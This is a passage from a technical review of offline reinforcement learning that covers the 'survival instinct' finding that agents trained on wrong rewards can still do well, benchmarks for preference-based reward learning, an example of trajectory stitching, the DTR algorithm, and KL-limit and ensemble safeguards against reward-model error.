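In robot experiments with offline data, a learner can succeed even when its rewards are useless, which is almost the opposite problem. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1, then trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. On several datasets for Hopper, a one-legged robot, agents trained with wrong rewards moved well and stayed upright longer than the policies that had generated the data. In a few cases they did better than agents trained with the true rewards.

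Li and colleagues explain this by two factors, the first of which is pessimism about unfamiliar situations. A pessimistic algorithm has to do well under every reward function that matches the given rewards on the data, including one that heavily penalises leaving the situations the data covers. The agent therefore learns to stay in familiar situations over the long term, whatever the rewards are, a tendency they call the survival instinct.

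The second factor is how the data were collected. Hopper's recorded trajectories end when the robot falls, so the data contain nothing after a fall, and an agent can stay within the data only by remaining upright. Imitating individual recorded actions isn't enough to keep it upright, because some of them lead to a fall several steps later.

The effect disappears when staying within the data doesn't separate good behaviour from bad. In the datasets for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, every trajectory lasts 1,000 steps, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. The true rewards also mattered more in datasets collected from many different policies, because such datasets offer many ways to stay within the data. More varied data can therefore hurt if the rewards are poor, although it helps if they are correct.

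Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had found a similar effect when they looked for suitable tests of reward learning. The table shows average returns over three runs of one offline algorithm, with a random policy for comparison:

| Dataset | True rewards | Same reward everywhere | Zero rewards | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
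| Hopper, medium quality | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed past policies | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | −286 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Merging traffic, random data | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

On the first three datasets, a preference learner could score well without learning anything from the judge. The maze and traffic datasets are better tests because training with constant rewards gives much worse results than training with true ones. Both papers suggest also training the agent with wrong rewards and counting only the improvement over that result as evidence of reward learning.

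The Meta-World datasets used to test APPO, PVO and MCP pass this check by design. Li and colleagues made other datasets for Meta-World tasks, with 110 trajectories each. On these, two of the pessimistic algorithms generally matched or beat imitation even with wrong rewards. Whether a benchmark tests reward learning therefore depends on its data as well as its task.

Reward learning does work on some tasks that can't be solved with trivial rewards. In a smaller maze, Shin and colleagues learned a reward from ten comparisons. Their agent reached 94% of the performance it had with true rewards when half the comparisons were chosen by ensemble disagreement, and 78% when all were random. Their method also taught an agent to circle a maze anticlockwise, although no recorded trajectory contained a complete circuit. All six people who tried to teach it this task succeeded.

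### How stitching defeats pessimism

The anticlockwise circuit required the agent to join pieces of different recorded trajectories, which is called stitching. The same ability can spread errors in the learned reward. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with six states and four recorded trajectories. The true reward for moving from state 4 to state 5 is 2, but the learner estimates it as 3. The other rewards below are illustrative:

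| Trajectory | In the data? | True return | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 → 5 | Yes | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 → 4 → 6 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 2 → 4 → 5 | Yes | 3 | 4 |
| 2 → 4 → 6 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 → 4 → 5 | No | 2 | 3 |

The estimated rewards rank all four recorded trajectories correctly. But an agent that starts in state 1 can combine the first step of the second trajectory with the last step of the third. This combined route has a higher estimated reward than the route through state 3, although it is actually worse.

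Ordinary offline pessimism doesn't prevent this mistake, because both steps appear in the data and there is no unfamiliar action to avoid. FREEHAND would prevent it if its confidence set contained the true rewards as well as the estimated ones. The stitched route scores 0.5 higher than the recorded route 1 → 3 → 5 under the estimated rewards but 0.5 lower under the true ones, so it scores lower in the worst plausible case. The common two-step method fits a single reward function first and applies pessimism only afterwards, by which point it has discarded the uncertainty about rewards.

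Tu and colleagues' algorithm, DTR, limits stitching instead. It trains a policy to imitate recorded trajectories with high estimated returns, and gradually gives more weight to choosing actions with high estimated values. It also rescales the scores of each reward model in an ensemble before averaging them. On nine walking and running datasets with human labels, DTR averaged 82.9 on a normalised scale, against 77.4 for the best earlier method and 73.3 for IQL with a learned reward. Removing the gradual change in weight lowered the score to 79.6, and removing the rescaling lowered it to 80.3.

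Six of the nine datasets are for Hopper and HalfCheetah, where trivial rewards often work nearly as well as true ones. DTR's advantage may therefore come partly from staying close to good trajectories rather than from using the preferences better. On six datasets for a robot hand, DTR averaged 49.1 against 38.1 for IQL, but scores varied widely between runs on some tasks.

### Safeguards and their counterparts in the theory

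Aouad and colleagues describe the consensus recipe for language models as keeping the trained policy within a fixed KL divergence of a reference model. This resembles favouring policies that the data cover, as in the theory, but the developer has to choose the limit. Their analysis suggests setting it near ln(pM), which for M = 300,000 comparisons is 12.6 if p = 1 and 8.0 if p = 0.01. Since p isn't directly observable, the rule is mainly a guide to how the limit should grow with the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising it by about 2.3.

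Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and refit the reward model, as Gao and colleagues recommend, though this makes the learning on-policy rather than offline. Using their formula for reinforcement learning, they calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds adds β · d · ln k to the final gold reward, so four rounds add about 1.4βd. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up to d. New rounds reduce only the decline described by β, because refitting doesn't remove the random error that already limits α.

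Ensembles with a disagreement penalty are the closest counterpart to FREEHAND's confidence set. But an ensemble contains only the handful of well-fitting reward functions that training happened to find. If none of them is close to the true reward function on the replies that the policy comes to prefer, even the lowest score in the ensemble can be too high, and the step in FREEHAND's proof that rules out overestimating the learned policy no longer holds.
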